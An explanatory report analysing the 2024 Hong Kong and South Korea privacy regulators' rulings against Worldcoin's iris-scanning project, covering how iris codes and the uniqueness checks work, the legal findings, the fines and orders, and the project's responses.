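# Hong Kong and South Korea privacy regulators' actions against Worldcoin

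## What Worldcoin collects when it scans a person

In May 2024 Hong Kong's privacy regulator, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data (PCPD), ordered Worldcoin to stop scanning people's faces and irises in the city. The PCPD's *The Operation of the Worldcoin Project in Hong Kong* gives the reasons. In September 2024 South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) fined the two organisations behind the project a total of 1.104 billion won and told them to correct several practices, as Asia Business Daily's *Collection and Use of 'Sensitive Information' Iris Codes* (2024) reported. The PIPC did not order the scanning to stop.

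Worldcoin's founders, including OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, wanted a way to tell people from software online. Software can pass for a person on many websites, and one person can use it to run thousands of accounts. Worldcoin's solution is the World ID, a digital credential that each person should be able to get only once. When the project launched in July 2023, Fortune (2023) described its declared purpose as preserving "humanness" as artificial intelligence takes over more of the world. People who signed up in Hong Kong and South Korea also received WLD, the project's cryptocurrency token.

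The project renamed itself World in October 2024, after both rulings. It had about 15 million verified users by September 2025. *Privacy-Preserving Iris Recognition* (Karakosta, Alhedaithy and Knottenbelt, 2026) describes a system that compares irises across "millions of users".

### From the app to the World ID

The fullest public account of a sign-up comes from BayLDA, the data protection authority in Bavaria, which inspected the project's European offices there in September 2023. BayLDA described the European process, so the consent screens may have differed in Asia, but the PCPD's shorter description has the same main steps.

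A person signing up in December 2023 installed the World App on their phone. When first opened, the app generated a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key never left the phone, and the public key became the person's World ID if the scan succeeded. The person confirmed that they were at least 18, accepted the terms of use and gave the required consent to the processing of their biometric data. The app also asked for optional consent to let the project keep their images. It then showed a QR code.

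She takes the phone to an Orb operator, an independent business contracted to host the scanning device and paid in WLD. The Orb is a shiny ball about the size of a large grapefruit, and according to Fortune there were some 1,500 at launch. She holds the QR code up to it, then faces it while its cameras photograph her face and eyes, partly in infrared light. Software inside the Orb checks that she is a real person and is not wearing a contact lens with a faked iris pattern. If she passes, the Orb uses the eye images to compute an iris code, a long string of ones and zeros that summarises the texture of the iris. It signs the code digitally and sends it over an encrypted connection to the project's servers.

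The servers compare her code with every code already on file. If they find a match, the Orb signals a refusal with light and sound, and she gets no World ID. If there is no match, the servers store her code and add her public key to a blockchain, a public ledger copied across many computers. She then has a working World ID and receives a fixed amount of WLD, with further grants at intervals.

When a website later asks a user to prove that she is human, her phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that she holds the private key to one of the public keys on the ledger without revealing which one. The proof reveals only that she has enrolled. However, BayLDA found that each use of the World ID also sends her IP address to Worldcoin.

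### How the system compares two irises

The project's white paper, reproduced in WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, describes how the Orb processes an eye image. A machine-learning model first labels every pixel as pupil, iris, eyelash and so on. Software then unrolls the ring of the iris into a rectangle, which removes differences in pupil size and distance from the camera. Next it applies Gabor filters, small wave patterns that respond to texture of a particular scale and direction. At each point on a grid, the software records whether each of the response's two components is positive or negative, which gives two bits. It discards the strength of the response because lighting affects it. *Large-Scale MPC* (Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024), which has two co-authors from the Worldcoin Foundation, describes a system in which the resulting code is 12,800 bits long. A second string, the mask,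 marks the bits to ignore because an eyelash or eyelid was in the way.

Two photographs of one eye never give exactly the same code. Cryptography Engineering (2023), a blog on cryptography, likens the iris code to a fuzzy "hash". An ordinary hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if a single character of the file changes, whereas similar images of an iris give similar codes. The system therefore looks for closeness, which it measures as the share of bits that differ (the fractional Hamming distance):

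distance = (bits that differ, among those readable in both codes) ÷ (bits readable in both codes)

A distance below a fixed threshold counts as a match. Here is an invented example with ten bits and an invented threshold of 0.35:

| | Code | Bits that differ from the stored code | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored code | 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 1 1 | | | |
| Same eye, later visit | 1 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 1 1 | 1 of 10 | 0.1 | Match: refuse the sign-up |
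| A stranger's eye | 0 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 | 5 of 10 | 0.5 | No match: accept |

If an eyelash had covered the last two positions on the later visit, the mask would remove them and the distance would be 1 in 8, or 0.125, which is still a match.

The stranger's score of 0.5 is typical. Each bit is as likely to be a one as a zero, so the codes of two unrelated eyes differ in about half their bits, as the University of Cambridge's *Quick Primer* explains. Because heads tilt and eyes rotate in their sockets, the system tries each new code at 31 slightly different rotations. According to the white paper, keeping the best match lowers the average score between strangers to 0.45, and the chance of a stranger's eye scoring below 0.38 is about 1.6 in ten million. Two images of the same eye generally score below 0.3, so a threshold in the gap separates the two groups.

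That small chance of error matters more as the database grows, because each newcomer is compared with everybody already in it. If *p* is the chance of a false match in one comparison and *n* is the number of people on file, the chance of wrongly refusing someone who has never enrolled is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With the project's early, deliberately cautious estimate of one in a million for *p*, and a million people on file, that chance is 63 percent. The white paper later puts *p* at one in 40 trillion, which would make wrongful refusals very rare even among billions of users. The project tested 2.5 million pairs of images from 303 people and found no errors, but that result alone shows only that the rate is below roughly one in a million. The much lower figure is an extrapolation, and the project acknowledges in the white paper that it needs larger and more diverse test data.

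### Is this a human, and has this human signed up before?

The scan answers both questions in one visit, but answering them requires handling the person's data in very different ways. The Orb can answer the first, whether the person is human, by itself after looking at them once. The white paper pages in WorldDAO's *World ID* describe a local check that doesn't require the project to save any image.

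To check that a newcomer has not enrolled before, Worldcoin has to keep data derived from the eyes of every earlier user. Each user's iris code is therefore used in two ways. At sign-up, the servers compare it with the codes already stored, which BayLDA calls the active comparison. After that, they compare other people's codes with it, which BayLDA calls the passive comparison. Under Worldcoin's own consent form, users consented only to the active comparison. For the passive comparison, which has no obvious end, the project relied on its "legitimate interest", a ground in European law that does not depend on consent.

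The World App listed the iris code as data that a user could not delete, because someone who erased her code could enrol again and collect a second World ID. BayLDA gives the example of a person blocked by an internet service for breaking its rules, who could return under a new credential once her old code was gone. The refusal to delete therefore followed from the design at the time, though this does not establish that the design justified it.

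An iris code also lasts as long as the eye does. A person can change a stolen password, but Karakosta and colleagues point out that biometric traits are effectively irreplaceable. Somebody with a leaked code could search other databases for the same person, and researchers have shown that the code could be used to generate a fake iris image. The Foundation held that iris codes are anonymous, but the PIPC rejected that position.

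### What stayed on the device and what left it

| Data | Where it originated | Where it went |
|---|---|---|
| Private key | Phone | Nowhere |
| Public key (World ID) | Phone | Project's servers, then a public blockchain |
| Face and eye images, without the optional consent | Orb | Nowhere; the Orb deleted them |
| Face and eye images, with the optional consent | Orb | Project's servers, encrypted |
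| Iris code | Orb | Database on the project's servers |

Some early descriptions wrongly said that the iris code was stored on the blockchain. Biometric Update, a trade publication, listed this as a step in signing up, but BayLDA found that only the public key is stored there. The iris codes were stored in a central database, in plain text until May 2024, when the Foundation began splitting each code into parts. The PIPC found that the Foundation and its partner company had sent personal information from people in South Korea, including iris codes, to countries such as Germany.

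Users could not check that the Orb had deleted the images. The Conversation noted that people had to trust the company on this whichever option they chose.

The optional consent was called "Data Custody". Worldcoin told users that if they agreed, it could recompute their codes from the stored pictures when it changed the method that turns images into codes, and they would not have to visit an Orb again. The consent also let the project use the pictures for research and to improve the product. In Hong Kong, this meant training AI models for user verification and retaining the pictures for up to ten years, which the PCPD judged too long. The regulator did not name the models, but the white paper describes two that do this kind of work: one labels the parts of the eye, and the other rejects blurred or badly framed shots. According to the white paper, marking the eyelashes by hand in a single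 training image takes between 20 and 80 minutes, which gives some idea of why such pictures are valuable. The project promised never to sell the data or use it for anything except improving World ID, according to the white paper pages that WorldDAO hosts.

Anyone who declined Data Custody could still get a World ID, so the project did not need to keep the images to run the uniqueness check, which uses only the codes. Worldcoin withdrew the option in March 2024, according to The Block's *Worldcoin seeks to empower users and eliminates option allowing for storage*.

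### The Foundation and the company

Two organisations divided this work. The Worldcoin Foundation, based in the Cayman Islands, took over responsibility for the scan data on launch day, 24 July 2023. It became what European law calls the "controller", the body that decides why and how personal data is used. Tools for Humanity (TFH), an American company with a German subsidiary, develops the Orb. TFH and its subsidiary had been jointly responsible for the data from the earlier test phase. BayLDA found that after the launch TFH remained the controller only for the World App and otherwise handled data on the Foundation's behalf.

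Formally, the Foundation was responsible for the iris codes and TFH for the app. But TFH also ran the server that compared each new code with the old ones, according to the white paper text in WorldDAO's *Biometric Uniqueness Service*. The PCPD addressed its order to the Foundation alone, while the PIPC fined the Foundation and TFH separately.

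## Hong Kong's investigation and order to stop scanning

The PCPD opened the Hong Kong case on its own initiative because it was concerned that the project posed serious privacy risks. It made ten covert visits in December 2023 and January 2024 to six sign-up sites, in Yau Ma Tei, Kwun Tong, Wan Chai, Cyberport, Central and Causeway Bay. On the afternoon of 31 January 2024, its staff entered all six with court warrants. *Privacy Commissioner Urges the Public to Stay Vigilant about the Worldcoin Project* (2024), a statement the PCPD issued the same day, warned people not to disclose biometric data "arbitrarily". After two rounds of inquiries, the Privacy Commissioner, Ada Chung, published her findings on 22 May 2024.

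Worldcoin confirmed to the PCPD that it had scanned 8,302 people in Hong Kong. The PCPD did not report checking Worldcoin's figure.

The covert visits matter because several findings concern what Orb operators did, or failed to do, in front of participants, which a regulator can't learn from a consent form. But the PCPD did not publish its notes or say how many visits revealed each fault, so an outsider can't tell whether all six sites were equally bad.

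### What the PCPD found

The Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance (PDPO), Hong Kong's privacy law, sets out six Data Protection Principles (DPPs) for organisations that control personal data. The PCPD found breaches of four of them. It announced no breach of DPP 3, which covers data use, or DPP 4, which covers security, although the project kept its iris codes in plain text until that month.

DPP 1(1) allows an organisation to collect personal data only for a lawful purpose related to its work, and only as much as it needs for that purpose. The PCPD took the project's purpose to be checking that participants were human. It found that the project did not need face or iris images for this and that collecting them was excessive.

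Under DPP 1(2), the means of collection must be lawful and fair. The PCPD gave several reasons for calling Worldcoin's methods unfair:

- People had to register and give up their biometric data before they could receive tokens worth money.
- The privacy notice and the biometric consent form were not available in Chinese.
- Operators did not explain these documents or check that participants had understood them. Nor did they warn of the risks of disclosing biometric data or answer questions.
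- Operators did not check that participants were at least 18.

The rule does not mention consent, but the PCPD judged fairness by consent. It found that participants had too little information to make an informed choice or give "a real consent". It did not say whether offering tokens would still have been unfair if the forms and explanations had been good.

DPP 1(3) lists what an organisation must tell people by the time it collects their data. According to the PCPD, Worldcoin did not tell participants what it would use their data for, whether they had to supply it, who might receive it, and how they could ask to see or correct it. The PCPD added that people who mainly communicate in Chinese did not get this information because the Chinese documents were missing.

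The finding on retention falls under DPP 2(2), which forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires. The PCPD held that training AI models did not justify keeping face and iris images for up to ten years. This finding affects only people who agreed to Data Custody, which the project had withdrawn two months before the ruling. The PCPD did not report how many of the 8,302 had agreed. It also made no finding about how long the project could keep the iris codes of everyone who enrolled.

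DPP 5 requires organisations to be open about their data policies. The PCPD again relied on the lack of a Chinese privacy notice, which contributed to three separate findings. The project had supplied a Chinese version by the time of the ruling, but this did not change the result because the PCPD had seen no evidence that the new version was adequate or effective.

DPP 6 gives people the right to see and correct their data. Worldcoin's consent form warned that the system might wrongly identify someone as already signed up, but the project gave users no way to report such a mistake. A person whose iris code falsely matches a stranger's may be refused each time she tries to sign up.

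The PCPD found this breach of DPP 6 but based its enforcement notice, a binding order to the Worldcoin Foundation, only on DPPs 1(1), 1(2), 1(3), 2(2) and 5. It did not explain why it left out DPP 6.

### Did the project need to scan people's eyes?

The finding under DPP 1(1), that the project should not have collected the images at all, matters most for whether Worldcoin could ever return to Hong Kong. The project can translate a form or train its operators, but if the scan itself is excessive, better paperwork can't fix that. Protos' *Hong Kong bans WorldCoin, but for how long?* (2024) suggested that the ban might not be permanent, because the faults looked simple to correct. It listed the missing Chinese documents, the lack of transparency and the failure to tell people how the project would use their data, but left out the DPP 1(1) finding.

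The PCPD's published argument for that finding is one paragraph long. It said the project did not need face images to establish that participants were human, because the operators could see this for themselves. It then reasoned that collecting either face or iris images was excessive because there were less intrusive ways "to verify the identity of the participants", though it did not name any. It gave extra weight to the grave harm that a leak of biometric data could cause.

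The law firm BCLP's *Worldcoin directed by HK data privacy regulator to cease operations* (2024) describes the first step differently: the face images are unnecessary because the iris scan had already shown that the participant was human. That would imply that the iris scan was useful. The PCPD's own text does not imply this, since it has the operator confirm that the participant is human.

In its published argument about whether the scan was necessary, the PCPD did not mention repeat sign-ups or the project's check for them. An operator can see that a person is human, but not whether they have already enrolled in another district or country. The PCPD knew about the check, because its DPP 6 finding is about people whom the check wrongly turns away.

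This gap matters because whether data collection is excessive under DPP 1(1) depends on its purpose. If the purpose is to establish that somebody is human, the PCPD can easily argue that iris scans are excessive, because an operator can usually tell by looking. But if the purpose is to give each person only one World ID, the iris comparison checks whether someone has already registered, which no operator could tell by looking.

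Worldcoin's best argument concerns the second purpose, limiting each person to one World ID. If one person could collect many, a World ID would be useless to a website trying to limit people to one account each. Checking identity documents would work poorly for a worldwide project, since some people have no documents and others have them from several countries. It would also require people to reveal their names, which the iris check does not. Even an operator checking only that someone is human might miss a contact lens printed with a false iris, which the Orb's software looks for. The project would also have to trust its paid operators not to approve people who weren't there.

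The PCPD also has a good case, though it has to go beyond what the office published. The project presented the scan as proof of "humanness", and the PCPD found that it had not properly told participants why it was collecting their data. It would be awkward for Worldcoin to defend the scan by citing a purpose it had not properly explained to them. The face images are also hard to defend for either purpose, because the search for repeat sign-ups compares only iris codes.

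A less thorough check than iris scanning might have been good enough. Hong Kong residents carry numbered identity cards, so the project could have stored a scrambled version of each number and refused any card that had already been used. This would have missed some visitors and people with foreign papers, and identity card numbers are sensitive enough that the PCPD has a code of practice on them. Still, a regulator could reasonably decide that a few duplicate accounts in a scheme that hands out cryptocurrency are less harmful than a lasting database of iris codes.

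The PCPD's reasoning is therefore convincing on face images but incomplete on iris images. Its conclusion about irises may well be right, but to reach it the PCPD needed to argue either that a weaker check would be enough or that limiting each person to one World ID did not justify the scan. The published findings contain neither argument, though the PCPD may have made one in the notice itself or in its exchanges with the project.

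### What the order required

Section 50 of the PDPO allows the Commissioner to direct an organisation to remedy a breach and prevent it from happening again. The required steps may include ending a practice altogether. The PCPD used this power to direct the Foundation to stop all its operations in Hong Kong that involved scanning and collecting iris and face images with iris-scanning devices.

PCPD's *Complaints and Appeals* (2025), a chapter of its annual report that refers to Worldcoin only as "a cryptocurrency project", later described the order more broadly, as stopping all of the project's operations in Hong Kong, including scanning. Read literally, that would also cover the World App and the regular grants of WLD to people who had already enrolled. The narrower wording is probably more accurate, because it appears in the findings of 22 May and again in PCPD's *Report on the Work of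 the Office of the Privacy Commissioner* (2025), which the office submitted to the city's legislature.

The PCPD did not publicly order the Foundation to delete anything. Its account of the notice does not mention the images or iris codes of the 8,302 people already scanned, or any AI models trained on their pictures. It also includes no requirement for a way to report mistaken refusals, which fits with the absence of DPP 6 from the notice, and no conditions for resuming scanning. The order protected people who had not yet visited an Orb much more than those who had. *Privacy Commissioner’s Office Finds that the Operation of the Worldcoin Project* (2024), the PCPD's press statement of 22 May, invited people with questions about an existing World ID to contact the "relevant organisation and the PCPD" and asked the public to report any premises where scanning continued.

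Disobeying an enforcement notice is a crime under section 50A of the PDPO. A first conviction carries a fine of up to HK$50,000 (about US$6,400) and up to two years in prison, plus HK$1,000 for each day the offence continues after conviction. For later convictions, the maximum fine doubles to HK$100,000 and the daily penalty to HK$2,000. The PCPD's complaint-handling chart shows that a breach can lead to a police investigation and prosecution.

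### Appeal and aftermath

The Foundation could have appealed against the notice to the Administrative Appeals Board, a statutory body, within the 14 days that the PDPO allows. Of the 16 decisions that the Board issued on the PCPD's cases in 2024, it dismissed 12 appeals, allowed three and partly allowed one. Most appeals that year came from people who objected that the PCPD had not investigated or had ended an investigation, so the figures are only a rough guide to how Worldcoin might have fared. The PCPD's *Administrative Appeals Board Dismisses EC Healthcare's Appeal* (2025) describes a closer case, in which the Board rejected all three of a healthcare company's grounds for contesting an enforcement notice over the sharing of clients' data between its brands.

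There is no public sign that the Foundation appealed. The PCPD received one appeal against a served enforcement notice in the year to March 2025, which includes the 14 days the Foundation had to appeal, and it did not name the appellant. Its published list of the principles at issue in that year's appeals does not include DPP 5. An appeal against the whole Worldcoin notice would have involved DPP 5, so the appellant was probably somebody else.

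The project seems to have complied quickly. The Foundation said it was disappointed, but a Hong Kong Free Press reporter wrote that the banners and logos were gone from its office in the Jordan district by the afternoon of 22 May. The PCPD did not mention any breach of the order, prosecution, relaxation of the order or return to the city when it described the case to legislators in 2025, or in its annual report, which covers the period to March 2025. It is unclear whether the project has tried to return since then.

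### Why there was no fine

The PCPD cannot impose fines on its own authority, and breaking a Data Protection Principle is not in itself a crime in Hong Kong. The Worldcoin Foundation would have faced a financial penalty only if it had ignored the notice and a court had then convicted it.

The PCPD already wanted the power to impose fines before the Worldcoin ruling. Chambers' *Proposed enhancement of data privacy protection under the Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance* reported that in February 2024, three months before the order, the PCPD was studying amendments to the PDPO that included administrative fines. The government put the reform on hold that year because it feared the effect on business, according to the South China Morning Post. In 2025 the PCPD told legislators that fines were still among its preliminary proposals. Industry had complained about compliance costs for small firms,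 and the PCPD was considering whether to phase in the changes and how to set fines that firms could afford but that would still deter them. *Looking back, looking forward* (2026), a review of the year by the lawyer Pádraig Walsh, found that 2025 had brought only limited legislative reform to the city's privacy law.

A wave of hacking revived the plan in late 2026. On 30 November the government announced that it would amend the PDPO to add administrative fines to the existing penalties, according to *18項強化網絡安全措施陸續推出* (2026) from 香港政府新聞網, the government's news service. Officials are due to consult a legislative panel on 21 December 2026, so the power to impose these fines does not yet exist. The government said the fines would apply to organisations that break the rules, which could include one that collects too much data. But the proposal arose from data leaks, and whether the fines would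 cover a case like Worldcoin's will depend on the bill.

At present the PCPD can regulate contractors that handle data for someone else only indirectly. The planned amendments would let it investigate them, serve enforcement notices on them and fine them, according to 李 (2026), in *香港连续发生数十起黑客攻击致用户资料外泄事件，特区政府拟设强制通报及罚款机制*. The current limit may help explain why the 2024 order went to the Foundation alone. If the PCPD, like the Bavarian regulator, saw Tools for Humanity as handling the scan data on the Foundation's behalf, it could not give the company orders directly. The PCPD did not explain its choice.

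## South Korea's findings and fine

South Korea's inquiry began on 29 February 2024, a month after the Hong Kong searches, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced investigation into Worldcoin's collection and processing of personal data*. It followed complaints and press reports that Worldcoin was collecting biometric data without permission in exchange for tokens. The PIPC set out to examine how the project handled sensitive information and sent personal data abroad.

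IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in *South Korea investigates Worldcoin's data collection practices* (2024) that the project was scanning faces and irises at ten locations. Fintech News Hong Kong's *South Korea Fines Worldcoin U$790K Over Biometric Data Privacy Breaches* (2024) reported that by 6 September 2024, 93,463 people in South Korea had installed the World App and 29,991 of them had also had their irises scanned. That is about a third of those who installed the app, and more than three times the number scanned in Hong Kong.

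The PIPC's commissioners decided the case on 25 September 2024. Press accounts of the decision give its conclusions but only some of its reasoning.

### Notice and consent

South Korea's privacy law, the Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA), lets an organisation collect ordinary personal information on several grounds, including consent and a legitimate interest that clearly outweighs the person's rights. An organisation that relies on consent must first tell the person why it wants the information, what it will collect, how long it will keep and use it, and that they may refuse, along with any disadvantage of refusing.

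PIPA has stricter rules for sensitive information, which includes health, political opinions and biometric data processed to identify someone uniquely. An organisation may process it only if another law allows this, or if the person has received the same details and given separate consent. Legitimate interest is not enough, so once the PIPC had classed iris codes as sensitive, Worldcoin could not rely on it, as it had in Europe, to justify keeping old codes for comparison with new ones.

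The PIPC found that the Worldcoin Foundation had not properly told people why it was collecting their iris data or how long it would keep and use it. The Foundation had also failed to obtain separate consent. It had no Korean version of its biometric consent form until 22 March 2024, three weeks into the inquiry, according to The Block's *South Korea fines Worldcoin and Tools For Humanity for data privacy violations* (2024). It is unclear how many of the 29,991 people had signed up by then.

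Translating the consent form into Korean could not fix all of these problems. Consent to the use of sensitive information is valid only if the person is first told how long the organisation will keep it, so a form that omits this is inadequate in any language. It is also difficult for Worldcoin to state a retention period, because it must keep each code to check for repeat sign-ups for as long as the project enrols people.

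The complaints that prompted the inquiry were partly about the WLD tokens, but the South Korean regulator is not reported to have found that offering them made people's consent invalid. The PCPD, by contrast, had included the offer of tokens among its reasons for calling the collection unfair.

### Sending data abroad

PIPA forbids an organisation to send personal information out of the country unless one of several exceptions applies. The simplest is separate consent to the transfer. Before asking for it, the organisation must give the person these details:

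- what information it will send
- which country it will send it to, when and how
- the recipient's name and contact details
- what the recipient will use the information for and how long it will keep it
- how to refuse, and what happens if the person does

Another exception lets an organisation transfer data without consent to a foreign company that stores or processes it so that the organisation can carry out its contract with the person. The organisation must still publish the same details in its privacy policy or send them to the person.

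The PIPC found that the Foundation and Tools for Humanity (TFH) had both sent personal information, including iris codes, to countries such as Germany without telling people the country or the recipient's name and contact details. Three weeks before the ruling, at a press conference in Seoul on 4 September, TFH's chief privacy officer, Damien Kieran, presented the project as complying with Korean law. TFH said that iris data went abroad only after users had received notice and consented, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Worldcoin "Iris Data Used Only for Human Verification... Complying with Korean Laws"* (2024). This may be compatible with the PIPC's finding, because users could have consented on a screen that left out the details the law requires. TFH may also have been describing its practice in September rather than at the time of most of the scans.

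### Deletion and age checks

The Foundation had given people no way to ask it to delete their iris codes or stop processing them. PIPA gives people both rights and requires the procedure for using them to be no harder than the one used to collect the data. The Foundation added a delete function in April 2024, during the inquiry, according to CryptoSlate's *South Korea levies $860K fine on Worldcoin for compliance failures*.

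Worldcoin's general reason for refusing deletion, to stop people signing up twice, is a weak defence under PIPA. An organisation may refuse to erase data if another statute requires it to collect the data, and no such statute covers iris codes. The rules on halting processing are looser, because an organisation may refuse if stopping would unjustifiably harm other people's interests. The Foundation could have argued that duplicate accounts harm honest users. But it would have had to refuse each request individually and explain why, and it had given people no way to make one.

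The PIPC found that TFH did not properly check whether people signing up for the World App were under 14. Under PIPA, an organisation that needs consent to process the data of a child under 14 must get it from a parent or other legal representative. The Block reported that the inadequate checks continued until April 2024. The finding concerns the app rather than the Orb, so it does not establish that any child had an iris scan.

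### Is an iris code anonymous?

Most of the case against the Foundation depended on whether iris codes could identify particular people. PIPA does not apply to information that can no longer identify a particular person using reasonable time, money and technology, even when combined with other information. If iris codes met that test, the Foundation could have stored them without separate consent, sent them to Germany without telling anyone and ignored requests to delete them.

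Worldcoin argued that they did meet it. Laid out in steps, its argument was roughly this:

1. Comparing iris codes reveals only whether somebody has already signed up.
2. It does not reveal who that person is.
3. Information that cannot identify a specific person is anonymous.
4. Iris codes are therefore anonymous.

The legal test covers both how Worldcoin used the codes and what someone could find out from them with reasonable effort. The claim about repeat sign-ups fairly describes the use, since the check did not need a person's name and a match led only to a refusal. But Worldcoin already had the cameras and software needed to link a code to a person. Someone with that software, a copy of the database and a good infrared photograph of a woman's eye could compute her code, search for it, and learn that she had enrolled and which record was hers.

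The two sides disagree about whether "does not reveal who that person is" implies "cannot identify a specific person". Worldcoin has a respectable case if identifying someone means finding out their name. But if it means distinguishing them from everyone else, the check for repeat sign-ups is itself a form of identification, because it works only by recognising that the person at the Orb has signed up before.

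The wording of the law favours the broader meaning. PIPA's implementing decree covers personal information produced by technical processing of someone's physical characteristics "for the purpose of uniquely identifying that individual", and it does not require a name. Under the definitions in Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Personal Information Protection Act* (2023), personal information also includes pseudonymised information, which can identify someone only with the help of additional information. Removing names is therefore not enough to take data outside the law.

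The PIPC gave three reasons for classing the codes as sensitive biometric information, according to The Asia Business Daily.

**Worldcoin photographs people's irises directly and computes the codes from the images.** This establishes that each code began as information about a living person and results from processing a physical characteristic, but not that the finished code still identifies anyone. The average iris width of a thousand visitors also comes from photographs of real people, yet it identifies none of them. PIPA lists pictures among the things that can identify a person and counts collection as processing, so the Foundation was arguably handling personal information while the Orb photographed someone's face, whatever the status of the resulting code.

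**Irises are unique and cannot be changed or transferred, so each code is unique.** This is a much stronger point, because a code can then single out one person for life. Small differences between scans of the same eye do not weaken it. Uniqueness alone would not be enough, since a random receipt number is also unique but identifies nobody if the shop keeps no record of who received it. With an iris code, the person carries the matching record in her eye, where a suitable camera can read it.

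**Worldcoin links the codes internally to World IDs, so the codes work as identifiers for specific people.** If that link is easy to follow, it is the most direct reason the codes count as personal information under PIPA, which covers information that someone can easily combine with other information to identify a person. A World ID belongs to an app on a particular person's phone, and BayLDA found that using it sends an IP address to Worldcoin. Worldcoin's zero-knowledge proofs hide from websites which World ID someone is using, but the PIPC was concerned with the link inside the project's own systems. Press accounts do not explain how that link worked, so an outsider cannot judge how easily the project's staff could have followed it.

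The PIPC has the better argument, and would probably win even without the link to World IDs. Worldcoin computed lasting codes from people's bodies and built a system to recognise those people when they returned, which comes very close to the decree's definition.

TFH's technical defence does not change this. At the September press conference, it described the iris data as de-identified and stored in encrypted fragments, so that an attacker would have to break into every database to rebuild a code. That makes the codes harder to steal, but the system can still recognise people because it must be able to compare each newcomer with everyone on file. The defence also does not apply to the whole period under investigation, because the plain-text storage that BayLDA criticised lasted until 14 May 2024, more than ten weeks after the Korean inquiry opened.

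Calling the data "de-identified" doesn't help much either. PIPA lets organisations use pseudonymised information without consent for purposes such as statistics, scientific research and public-interest archiving. Checking for repeat sign-ups is none of these, and PIPA forbids anyone relying on that exception from processing the information to identify a person.

### The fines

The PIPC fined the Foundation 725 million won for its handling of sensitive information and for the transfers abroad, and fined TFH 379 million won for the transfers. The fines total 1.104 billion won (about US$830,000 at the time), or about 36,800 won (US$28) for each person scanned. CryptoSlate and Blockchain News Korea's *Personal Information Protection Commision Fined And Issued A Corrective Order On WorldCoin* (2024) both give the total as 1.14 billion won, but the separate fines they list add up to 1.104 billion.

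PIPA helps explain why the fines covered only some of the faults. It lets the PIPC impose this kind of fine for processing sensitive information without consent and for unlawful transfers abroad, but not for failing to provide a way to delete data. Poor age checks by themselves are not grounds for such a fine either, although processing a child's data without a parent's consent is.

The PIPC could also fine TFH even if it was only a contractor, because PIPA, unlike Hong Kong's law, applies its transfer rules and the fines for breaking them directly to contractors. Lee (2024), in *Worldcoin's iris-scanning crypto project fined for privacy violations in South Korea*, described TFH as responsible for processing personal data on Worldcoin's behalf.

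The amended PIPA took effect on 15 September 2023, according to Chambers' *Amended Enforcement Decree of the Personal Information Protection Act of Korea*. Under it, the PIPC can fine an organisation up to 3 percent of its total sales, but excludes sales unrelated to the breach when calculating the amount. If the organisation has no sales, or the PIPC cannot practicably calculate them, the maximum is 2 billion won. Within these limits, the PIPC considers how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, what the organisation gained, and whether it cooperated and put things right.

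No press account includes the PIPC's calculation for Worldcoin, so it is unclear which limit applied. Under the fixed limit, the Foundation's fine was 36 percent of the maximum and TFH's was 19 percent. If the 3 percent limit applied, relevant sales would have been at least 24 billion won for the Foundation and at least nearly 13 billion for TFH. The fixed limit seems plausible for the Foundation, which gave its tokens away to users, but this is a guess.

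The PIPC has also fined other companies for sending personal data abroad. In July 2024 it fined the shopping site AliExpress 1.97 billion won for passing customers' details to foreign sellers without telling the customers, according to IAPP. In January 2025 it fined the payment company Kakao Pay 5.97 billion won over transfers abroad, according to PIPC (2025). The Kakao Pay case involved about 40 million people, so the fine was about 150 won per person. Worldcoin's fine per person was nearly 250 times as large, but this does not mean that the PIPC considered Worldcoin's conduct that much worse, because the limits on fines depend on sales and not on the number of people affected.

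South Korea has since raised the maximum fine for some data leaks. From 11 September 2026, fines can reach 10 percent of total revenue for companies that leak the data of more than 10 million people, or that repeatedly leak data within three years through intent or gross negligence (Financial News, 2026). The higher limit would not have applied to the faults the PIPC found at Worldcoin, because none was a leak.

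### What the PIPC told them to change

The PIPC issued both corrective orders and improvement recommendations. A corrective order is binding. An organisation that receives a recommendation must make a sincere effort to follow it and report the result, but it has more room to decide how. The Asia Business Daily listed the required changes without separating the two kinds, and other reports classify them differently:

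| Who had to act | Required change | Reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | Obtain separate consent for sensitive information | Order (Fintech News Hong Kong); recommendation (Blockchain News Korea) |
| Foundation | Use iris and other personal data only for the original purpose | Order (Fintech News Hong Kong) |
| Foundation | Delete data effectively when a user asks | Order (Fintech News Hong Kong); recommendation (Blockchain News Korea) |
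| TFH | Check users' ages in the World App | Order (CryptoSlate); recommendation (Blockchain News Korea) |
| Both | Give people the required details about transfers abroad | Mandatory, type unclear (Fintech News Hong Kong) |

The Foundation had breached its legal duties on separate consent and deletion, so the instructions on those two points seem more likely to have been binding orders. The instruction about purpose may have been a precaution, since the regulator is not reported to have found that the Foundation used iris data for any other purpose.

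The PIPC did not ban scanning. The Block reported that the project could continue collecting sensitive data if it corrected the faults. This follows from PIPA, which allows organisations to process sensitive information with proper notice and separate consent. PIPA also limits collection to the minimum the purpose requires, and the organisation must prove that it has complied. The PIPC could have used this rule to ask whether Worldcoin needed iris scans at all, as the PCPD had done in Hong Kong, but no reported finding addresses that question.

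PIPA would also have allowed stronger measures. The PIPC can order an organisation to suspend processing or to stop sending data abroad, and it has sometimes required companies to destroy what they gained from a breach. In the Kakao Pay case, it ordered the payment company Alipay to erase an algorithm built with unlawfully transferred data, according to IAPP. In April 2025 it ordered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek to delete data it had already sent abroad. The reported orders to Worldcoin did not require it to erase the codes it had collected without valid consent, so people who had already been scanned by an Orb had to ask for deletion themselves.

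## How Worldcoin responded and what it changed

The Worldcoin Foundation replied to the Hong Kong order, and Tools for Humanity (TFH) replied to the South Korean fines. The Foundation said it was "disappointed" and, according to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin ordered to stop operating in Hong Kong*, maintained that Worldcoin "operates lawfully" and was designed to comply fully with Hong Kong's privacy law. It said the authorities had overlooked the project's data minimisation (collecting no more data than necessary), personal custody, iris code deletion and secure multi-party computation.

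Four months later, TFH welcomed the PIPC's decision and said the inquiry had found weaknesses in its "original disclosures" that the company had since remedied, The Block reported. TFH said the investigation "effectively concludes" that its operations, including the use of the Orb, comply with PIPA. Its chief privacy officer, Damien Kieran, said only that the company respected the results, according to Asia Business Daily.

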